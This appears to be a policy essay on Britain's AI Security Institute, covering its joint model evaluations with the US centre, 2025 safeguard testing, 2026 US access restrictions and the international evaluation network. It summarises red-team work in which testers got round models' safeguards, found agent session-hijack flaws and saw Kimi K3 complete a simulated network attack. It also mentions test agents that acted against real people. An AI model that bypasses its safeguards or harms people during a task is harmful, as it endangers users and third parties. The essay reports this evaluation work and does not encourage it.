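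Other bodies already do part of this job. The trade association techUK leads the industry group of a government-backed assurance consortium, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The government has also chosen a slower route than Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose. It wants to certify individual professionals first and treats the accreditation of firms as a longer-term goal, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

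Cavanaugh and Camilleri value the institute as an honest broker, partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But foreign governments may trust it less if it also has to win business for British firms. The institute could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing its tools and requirements for everyone and leaving export promotion to another part of government.

### Checking that countries keep their promises

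Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to lead on one or two neglected research topics. One candidate is technology for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. Another is verification, meaning ways to check that companies or countries are keeping to an agreement about AI. If two governments agreed to limit the training of new models, for example, each would want to know whether the other's data centres were training a model or only running existing ones.

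Milton (2026) makes the fullest case for a British programme in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. He runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that works on verification, and admits that he has a commercial interest. He estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on verification research and has about 15 engineers working on it full-time, and concludes that £10 million would put Britain in the lead. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also cite industry support for a British investment, but their source is Milton's essay, so the citation isn't independent evidence.

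Milton suggests that the institute begin with an inexpensive review of existing projects. Its staff could test whether the verification system detects model training disguised as ordinary use. Later, the institute could build its own team and run joint experiments with other governments. He points to Britain's practice weapons inspections of 1988 and 1990, which tested whether inspectors could confirm compliance at sensitive British sites without learning secrets.

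Verification research suits a state body better than most of the institute's work for outsiders. A rival country would use its intelligence services to defeat a verification system, so the people testing it need similar skills, and much of that knowledge is secret. The institute can draw on the NCSC more easily than a university laboratory could. Companies also have little reason to invest in verification before an agreement exists, and governments may hesitate to sign one they cannot verify.

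The tools could still go unused if no agreement follows. Britain might also lose its lead, because others see the same opportunity. In September 2026 the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argued that Australia could provide the verification. That competition weakens the argument about British influence, but somebody should still do the work. Spending £10 million, less than a tenth of the extra money the Treasury promised the institute in October, seems worth the risk.

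### Could universities and non-profits do it instead?

Outside organisations could do most of this work. The public-good argument explains why taxpayers should pay for shared tools and neutral research, but not why civil servants should produce them. Britain could pay a university to improve Inspect or a non-profit to study persuasion, as it pays outside laboratories for much of its other science.

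An institute does have some advantages. Its engineers use the tools every day on difficult tests, so they quickly find out what is missing, and it doesn't need developers' fees. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that outside checks on AI still rely on testers the companies choose. But it proposes using private auditors rather than a government laboratory. A federal body would accredit the auditors, collect fees from the industry and decide which auditor checks which company. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have made American agencies more vulnerable to partisan pressure, so a tester on the government payroll may not be neutral either.

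Much of the work for outsiders would also continue if the institute lost early access to new models. The persuasion experiments did not need early access, and Inspect does not either. But this makes the institute easier to replace, because anyone can buy access to a released model. If Britain closed the institute, Inspect would probably survive, since its licence lets anyone copy and change it and non-profits already do much of the maintenance. Verification research that drew on state secrets would be much harder to move elsewhere.

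## What have Britain and the United States done together?

Other organisations could take over much of UK AISI's research, but a university cannot represent the British government in dealings with the United States. Between 2024 and 2026, UK AISI and the US centre published joint evaluations of three AI models and tested a fourth with Singapore. They also helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix weaknesses in their products. There is much less public evidence that the two governments kept their other promises, especially the promise to exchange staff.

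### Why work with the United States?

Almost all the leading AI companies are American, as TIME pointed out when the two governments signed their first agreement on testing in April 2024. These companies decide when to release a model and how well to protect it, and the US government is best placed to influence them. Britain may achieve more by helping that government understand a danger than by appealing to the companies directly.

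Britain had a head start in 2024, which gave it something to contribute to a partnership with the United States. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, told TIME that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their own institute. Britain had also committed far more money to its institute than the United States had, but Donelan said that comparing the two budgets left out the expertise elsewhere in the US government. Later joint work supported her point.

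Two teams can also catch each other's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each team notices a dangerous ability 70 per cent of the time. If they work independently, at least one of them will notice it 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3²). But if they use the same questions and software, they will tend to miss the same things, and in the extreme case the second team adds nothing.

Two institutes can share methods or results, evaluate a model jointly, or exchange staff, and each requires a different degree of trust. Sharing a method may require almost none, since anyone can download UK AISI's Inspect. A result about an unreleased model may be a company's secret, and a visiting staff member may see many such results.

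### The memorandum of April 2024

Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists what the two sides "intend" to do, so none of it was a firm obligation. Two weeks later, Donelan told Parliament that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

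The most specific promise was to jointly test at least one publicly available model. The institutes kept it that autumn, when they and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model made by Meta. They used three existing sets of questions, at least two of which were probably too easy for the best models. That did not matter much because, according to NIST, the aim was to learn how to run a test together. The institutes' experts met every week to do so.

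The governments also promised a shared approach to evaluation, covering methods, infrastructure and processes, and partly achieved it. The US centre adapted two public tests to run on Inspect, and both institutes used the same basic design for the agents they tested. But each institute chose its own questions and its own way of grading difficulty, so the two institutes' scores were not directly comparable.

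Britain and the United States promised to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws and contracts. In June 2024, Anthropic reported an early case in which UK AISI tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its US counterpart. When the US centre reached its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI later that year, NIST said the centre planned to collaborate closely with UK AISI in giving the companies feedback. The exception for contracts could matter a great deal, because a developer's agreement with one institute may limit what that institute can share with the other. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

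Britain and the United States also aimed to do joint technical research. The evaluations count towards this, since both institutes learned about testing from them, but the AI Security Institute's list of publications includes little other research with the US centre.

The memorandum committed the institutes only to "explore" staff exchanges, but UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* said the agreement would enable "expert talent transfers", and the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised "expert personnel exchanges". The institutes' published accounts of their joint work do not mention anyone moving between them. They could have exchanged a few people without announcing it, but there is no good public evidence that they did. In May 2024, UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco, which brought it closer to American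 developers but did not place its staff in the US government.

The two governments also promised to build similar partnerships with other countries and to work on international standards. They pursued both partly through the Network.

### The joint evaluations of 2024

The institutes then went further than the memorandum required by testing two models before their release. These were an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Both models are long obsolete, but the evaluations remain the most detailed public record of how the institutes worked together.

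Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and interpretation. According to the technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first tried the model on practice tasks and read the logs to see whether it was failing for trivial reasons, such as a badly worded prompt. They corrected these problems, ran the full tests and gave the developer their initial findings before the release.

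The Sonnet evaluation covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 evaluation left out safeguards. For comparison, the institutes ran the same tests on the earlier Sonnet 3.5 and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and when they came to o1 they added the upgraded Sonnet. The main scores come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

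| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

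In the hacking tests, a model had ten attempts at each task and got credit if it succeeded at least once. "Apprentice" tasks suit someone with one to three years' experience in computer security. On the machine-learning test, a score of 0 per cent means no improvement and 100 per cent means matching the best human result.

Several of the differences are tiny. Sonnet did slightly worse than its best competitor on the American hacking test and slightly better on the British one, but each gap amounts to a single task, out of 40 American challenges and 14 British apprentice tasks.

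The British hacking score for o1 is also uncertain. The technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives it as 46 per cent in the summary, level with the upgraded Sonnet, but as 36 per cent in the detailed results. Sonnet's score had risen from 36 to 46 per cent in a month, but the number of apprentice tasks had fallen from 14 to 13. An error or a small change to the test could therefore make a model look noticeably better or worse.

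The institutes published only the American results on biology, because UK AISI chose not to release its own. The US centre used multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without extra software, Sonnet did much worse than human experts on everything except reading tables, but with specialist software it slightly outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Both institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards. The US centre used publicly known methods of getting round them, UK AISI added its own, and both usually succeeded.

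The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release. They had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the models might have done better with more time and spending. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their setup to help it, but a version without these problems might have scored higher. OpenAI's safety report on o1, the OpenAI system card, mentions the tests but not their results.

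### What the second institute added

The hacking results for o1 are the best argument for having two teams. In the American test, o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model did. In the British test, it did no better than the upgraded Sonnet. A government might have concluded that o1 was generally better at hacking if it had only the American result, or that there had been no advance if it had only the British one. Together, the results suggested a narrow improvement in cryptography.

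The British tasks also helped address a weakness in the American ones. All 40 American challenges were public, so a model might have seen the solutions during training, whereas UK AISI had developed 32 of its 47 tasks privately. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks, as one would expect if it had seen some of the public ones. The sample was too small to be sure, but the overall findings did not depend on the public tasks.

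The United States contributed people whom Britain could not have called on alone. Specialists from the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, and from the federal cybersecurity agency reviewed o1's hacking attempts. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Donelan had mentioned this wider government expertise in April.

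However, neither institute checked the other's numbers or repeated its tests. Because both used Inspect and similar agents, a fault in the shared software could have affected both sets of results. Common methods make results easier to compare but reduce the chance that one team will notice what the other has missed. Each team could have repeated a sample of the other's tests before seeing the results, which would have taken little work and might have caught the conflicting figures for o1.

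A single institute with more money could also have run a wider range of tests, but it would have found it harder to get help from another government's specialists or to produce findings that two governments endorsed. It is unclear how much the joint endorsement achieved, because the institutes' published summaries do not mention any change that Anthropic or OpenAI made as a result.

### Repairs in 2025

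The work in 2025 led more clearly to action. In September, both companies described weaknesses they had fixed after the two government bodies found them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two separate projects. The US centre examined ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and discovered the danger only after further work. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

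UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, its staff met with OpenAI staff about once a week and tested successive versions of the safeguards. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed product settings, improved how it enforced its rules and retrained some of the filters that detect dangerous requests. UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Its testers had confidential information and were exempt from bans, so a real attacker would have struggled to find some of the same weaknesses.

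Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI successive versions of the filters it used on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The two bodies found several weaknesses that Anthropic patched individually. One successful attack revealed a deeper problem, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards. Some of these discoveries came after the products were public, as did the American tests of the finished ChatGPT Agent, so not all the benefits depended on access before release.

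These cases are better evidence of practical effect than the evaluations of 2024, because the institutes found problems that the companies then fixed, but they are weaker evidence of cooperation between governments. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that the US centre completed its work "in partnership with" UK AISI, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also praises the partnership. However, OpenAI describes the two bodies as working on different problems, and Anthropic does not say which of them found what. Dividing the work avoids duplication, but it also means that neither team checks the other's work. Either institute could probably have found most of these weaknesses alone.

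The public also learned less than in 2024, when the governments published long technical reports with scores and margins of error. In 2025 they mostly referred readers to accounts by the companies, which want to appear responsible and gave few measurements. There is little reason to doubt that the repairs happened, but outsiders cannot judge how much safer they made the products.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

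President Trump and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The two countries' AI institutes appear in the last of eight items on AI, after scientific research, space and exports. The governments say in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* that the institutes will pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They are to develop best practice in measurement science and standards for AI models, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange talent.

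The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* says that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The change of focus is clearer than the added strength. The 2024 memorandum promised a joint test and wide sharing of information, and neither is in the new clause. The clause is firmer on staff, since the governments now planned to exchange people rather than just explore the idea. But when NIST restated the partnership's aims a week later, it included measurement, standards and understanding and left out the exchange of talent.

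The deal is not legally binding and commits no money. It was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic agreement between the two countries, so a trade dispute could delay the plans for the institutes. The institutes could still work together in the meantime, because the governments stated that the deal would not affect their existing agreements.

### What is on record for 2026

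The clearest joint work of 2026 is an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Moonshot planned to make the model's weights available for download by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so governments and companies had up to four days to prepare before anyone could run the model on their own computers.

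The institutes used a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, built on 41 recent flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, which the best models managed on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes also ran the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI had used to test Mythos. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

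The institutes called the results preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests they could run. They did not say which of them ran each test, so readers cannot tell whether one team checked the other's work or contributed a different part. But Britain contributed the simulated network, and the charts credit the US centre.

Both governments had their own reasons to test Kimi K3. The Trump administration had told the US centre to assess rival countries' systems, and UK AISI was already measuring how quickly open-weight models were catching up. They didn't need Moonshot's permission because the model was already on the market, but they needed American developers' cooperation to test the American models used for comparison with their safeguards switched off. The case shows that the institutes could still produce a useful joint result quickly when their interests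 coincided, but not that they would do the same for a new American model.

Microsoft announced agreements with both bodies on 5 May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says its work with the US centre is on better ways to probe models for unexpected behaviour and misuse, including shared datasets and procedures. Its work with UK AISI covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft does not say that the two institutes will test its models together or see each other's results. If the institutes do not share their results, Microsoft will know more about each one's findings than the other does.

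The public record shows little other cooperation in 2026. Of the posts UK AISI had published by late October, only the Kimi K3 assessment names the US centre as a partner in its title. The two may well have cooperated more than the record shows, because much of their work is secret and the US centre had stopped publishing its research by November. Relations were strained for part of the autumn, until the White House dropped its request that developers withhold new models from UK AISI, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. The governments could make the partnership easier to judge, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing how many models they have tested together and how many staff have spent time at the other institute.

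## How far can a smaller country rely on the United States?

A smaller country might fund an AI institute in the hope that good technical work will earn it lasting influence in Washington and early access to American models. British expertise did not prevent the US government from moving twice between June and October 2026 to restrict foreign access to new American models, even though Britain ought to be where this is most likely to work. Britain has the largest institute, American companies have fixed flaws that its testers found, and the two governments have cooperated on AI since their 2024 memorandum.

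### Washington asks to go first

Until the spring of 2026 the Trump administration had mostly left AI developers alone. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that on 5 May the US centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updates to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 21 May Trump was due to sign an executive order on reviewing models before release, but he refused. PBS reports that he told journalists he did not want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China and everyone else.

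He signed a milder version on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before other "trusted partners" receive it. The rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by a Washington lobbying firm. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that the National Security Agency runs secret benchmarks as part of the scheme. The order rules out compulsory licences for new models, but a commentary on the legal website Mondaq suggests that companies may feel they have little choice about taking part, because refusing could harm their reputation and attract national security scrutiny.

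A foreign institute's place in the queue to test a new model matters most. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before launch. If UK AISI can start at once, it has time for its most intensive tests, which take several weeks. If it must wait 30 days for the Americans to finish, it has 12 days left, enough for its standard tests but probably not for full expert red-teaming. The US government also has a say in who comes next, since the order lets developers choose their trusted partners together with the government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

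Foreign governments had little information to plan with. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the administration met technology companies on 4 August to settle the details of the review, which would cover only closed models. More than a month later, the administration still had not published those details, according to CBS News.

### The June ban

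On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the University of Surrey. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban even covered foreign employees of American companies and people defending the computer networks of America's partners.

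Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. But the government did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis is a 2018 law on exports with both civilian and military uses. The department has often used that law to send private letters restricting sales of computer chips to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used it to bar every foreigner from accessing a product.

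Anthropic said that officials imposed the ban because they were worried about a method of getting round the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses involved were minor and common to other companies' models. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter, obtained by Reuters, cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The two explanations are compatible, since a weak safeguard matters more if a hostile intelligence service can exploit it. Neither is a strong reason for shutting out allies, although a blanket ban is easier to enforce than one with exceptions.

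Britain had an unusually good claim to an exemption. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release, and that it had used them to identify risks. Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions, but by 22 June reports indicated that Washington would refuse Britain's request, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026).

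The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic was still waiting to give its international partners access to Mythos 5, in coordination with the government, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

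The episode is only limited evidence against the idea that competence protects a country. The ban mainly restricted who could use the models, whereas the institute's claim rests on testing them. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own cyber evaluations by late July, so Britain's testers seem to have regained access fairly quickly, if they ever lost it.

The White House was also getting involved in decisions about other companies' models. In late June two of its offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributes this to a single unnamed source and quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". The Next Web's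 *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that OpenAI and Anthropic now need the government's approval for their lists of early users. The White House says participation is voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute this.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic and other companies. The institute still tested another new American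 model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that same week.

On 22 September Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, but that the White House did not reply to questions and neither company would comment. The White House's request is therefore well established. Press reports linked it to the three models released that week, but Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, could not get either company to confirm the link.

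A senior American official told Politico that this was because the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and because the developers were "American companies". The official said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

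The security argument has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government will want that to be its own defenders. But this is a better reason to delay sales to foreign customers than to keep out a friendly government's testers, who would report the flaws they found. The White House might also have worried about leaks, or about the incident in July when UK AISI's test agents acted against real people, though neither appears in the official's reported explanation. Leaks are already a serious risk without British involvement. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

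It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request. Butcher writes that it did, but Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported the company's decision on 9 September, 15 days before the request became public. The White House may have asked privately before then, which would fit the official's remark about every new model. Or Anthropic may have been cautious about starting another dispute, after the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk in February and the Commerce Department banned its products in June.

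### What is known about the reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times. The Cabinet Office said the next day that tests of the latest models had begun, which is good confirmation that access had returned. But the claim that Narayan's lobbying played a role rests on the Telegraph's account, and neither government has published the terms on which access resumed.

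The institute went without new models for roughly the 17 days between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The wait was probably longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September. It may have been shorter for other models, because the restrictions could have ended before the Telegraph reported it. In December the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards switched off, which shows that its cooperation with OpenAI had resumed.

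### A quieter partner in Washington

While the White House was taking more control of access, the US centre was publishing less. Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped making its reports public, only weeks after it had issued the Kimi K3 assessment with UK AISI. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, so the new arrangement remains unconfirmed.

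Critics fear that the administration will politicise technical judgements about dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and that it may alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such institutions. Others argue that closer ties to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs because it has a small budget and no permanent head.

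The critics and the optimists could both be right, because a better-funded centre might also be less independent. For Britain, the optimists' argument is stronger than it first appears, because the September request came from the White House and the June ban from the Commerce Secretary. British scientists could have had excellent relations with their American colleagues without influencing either decision. A centre with more influence at the White House might be able to argue for sharing models with Britain, but it would also find it harder to send Britain a result that embarrassed an American company or the president.

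Losing public reports harms countries with fewer connections more. UK AISI may still see American results in private. An institute in a smaller country may have had only the published reports, in which case it can no longer compare its findings with American ones. Britain also loses something, because a partner that shares results privately can choose which ones to share.

### Did competence win access back?

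The reversal has two plausible explanations. One is that Britain regained access because its institute was useful to the United States. UK AISI is far better funded than the US centre and had already helped American companies make their products safer. Shutting it out would have deprived those companies of free expert help and the US government of a second opinion. On this view, Narayan's lobbying worked because Washington valued the work of the institute he represented.

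The other explanation is that access depends on political favour. UK AISI's skill hardly changed between late September, when the White House wanted it to wait, and mid-October, when it was testing again, so skill alone cannot explain why access stopped and then resumed. The politics had changed by then, because a minister had lobbied and the administration was becoming more willing to make demands of developers. On 9 October, for example, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents.

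The restriction may also have ended because US agencies finished their reviews, which the White House had asked the companies to wait for. In that case, nobody in Washington had to be persuaded of the institute's value or do Britain a favour. The Telegraph's account of a reversal is evidence against this, but a government about to lift a restriction anyway might well let an ally take the credit.

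A quick return of access is what all these explanations would predict, so it does little to separate them. The following evidence would be more useful:

- **How other countries fared.** If Washington also made an exception for institutes that test much less, friendship between governments probably mattered more than skill. If only Britain regained access, the institute's value becomes a better explanation, though not a certain one, because Britain is also an especially close ally.
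- **What Britain offered.** Records of Narayan's lobbying could show whether he talked about test results or about unrelated matters such as trade.
- **Whether Americans use the work.** Requests from US agencies for British tests, or changes they made because of them, would show that UK AISI is hard to replace.
- **What happens in the next quarrel.** Burnham wants common international safety standards, while Trump prefers American developers to police themselves. If British access survived an open disagreement over this, that would be strong evidence that competence protects it.

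The evidence so far best supports a modest version of the claim. Competence gives Britain something to bargain with, and a country without it would have had less reason to ask for access and less to offer in return. But the White House still made Britain wait, and a minister apparently had to intervene before the institute could resume its work.

Influence may last longer than access. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the American testing programme was originally meant to mirror safety institutes in Britain and the EU. An administration that came to office hostile to AI regulation now reviews models before release. Britain can claim a small part of the credit, though alarm over Mythos and cyber-attacks probably mattered more. But the American programme also weakens Britain's position, because British tests filled a gap when Washington did little testing. Washington now has a reason to test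 models first and less need of outside help.

### What a smaller country can do

The simplest response is to make better agreements with developers. A company could promise, for example, to tell the institute promptly when it is holding a model back, or to let the institute keep testing models it already has. Such terms would make a break in access less disruptive but would not prevent one, because a company cannot ignore an order from its own government and will be reluctant to refuse even a request. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends negotiating guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The promise should come from the US government, since it was behind both the ban and the September request. But such promises can be weak. The technology deal that Britain and the United States signed in 2025 is not legally binding. A useful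 guarantee would at least set a maximum delay and name the officials who must settle a dispute.

A legal right of access would give British officials more leverage over companies, but not over the US government. It would therefore be most useful when a company was reluctant to cooperate for its own reasons, and least useful in a dispute like September's. Suppose Parliament required developers to submit a model before selling it in Britain, and the US government then forbade them to share it. A developer could obey both governments only by keeping the model off the British market. British customers would lose out, and the institute would still not see the model. The threat of lost sales would be more effective if it came from a large market such as the EU.

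The institute could also concentrate on models that are already available, including open-weight ones, which the American review does not cover. Much of its research would continue, though it would learn about new dangers later. However, the most dangerous models may never go on general sale. Only around 50 organisations could use Mythos 5 when it launched, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The June ban also showed that a model already on sale can suddenly become unavailable.

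Some British commentators responded to the ban by calling for a home-grown AI industry. A country with its own frontier developer would not have to ask Washington for access, but few countries can afford one. The paper from Surrey more realistically recommends that a mid-sized country invest in the AI capability it can afford, especially in training people, and keep spending on basic computer security. Basic security is a sensible priority because it protects hospitals and banks against a new model even if nobody in Britain has tested it.

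Finally, a smaller country can work with other partners. Britain and the EU had the same complaint in June, and Washington might find it harder to refuse several governments that asked together for fair notice and a fixed place in the queue. Institutes could also share the work of testing released models, which they can reach without American permission, so that each learned more from them. These partnerships would not replace American access, because no other ally has developers to match OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

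## What does cooperation among many institutes add?

Many of the partners a smaller country might turn to already belong to the Network. Its ten members have learned a good deal from one another about testing models, and have kept working together through a change of American president. But membership does not give a country access to unreleased models, and no member has to follow what the others agree to.

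### The gains, and what they assume

Cooperation should save work, because institutes can share tests and software. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that institutes with early access to British and American methods could avoid duplicating that work and contribute something new. Sharing saves work only if institutes want to measure the same things and trust each other's work enough not to repeat it. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture".

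A network should also make results comparable, so that a score from Tokyo means the same as one from London. Thurnherr expects developers to benefit, because they could spend less effort reconciling conflicting demands and more on safety. Common standards would also give them less reason to move to whichever country has the weakest requirements. All this assumes that scores differ mainly because institutes test in different ways. If a model behaves differently in Japanese and in English, a single common test may hide the difference.

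The third hope is that scientists will keep talking when their governments fall out. This can help only if politicians allow those conversations and the scientists can reach someone with the power to act.

### From safety to measurement

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, they divided the work into three tracks: AI-generated content, testing, and risk assessment of advanced systems. The slides also record that, after the change of administration in Washington, members had not settled who would chair the Network between the Paris summit of February 2025 and that July.

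Members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agreed. Some are close to truisms, such as that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. Others are more demanding, such as checking transcripts for errors and estimating how uncertain each result is. Members and companies left open what evaluators should keep secret, and could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

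In July 2026 the Network met with companies and civil society groups in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members had completed their first guidance document and would next work on further practices, especially for testing agents.

### One model, three scores

The Network's first joint test showed how easily institutes can get different results from the same model. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4 per cent (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes compared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's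 text and in how much they let the model write while reasoning. Once they had corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, within two points of the other two scores.

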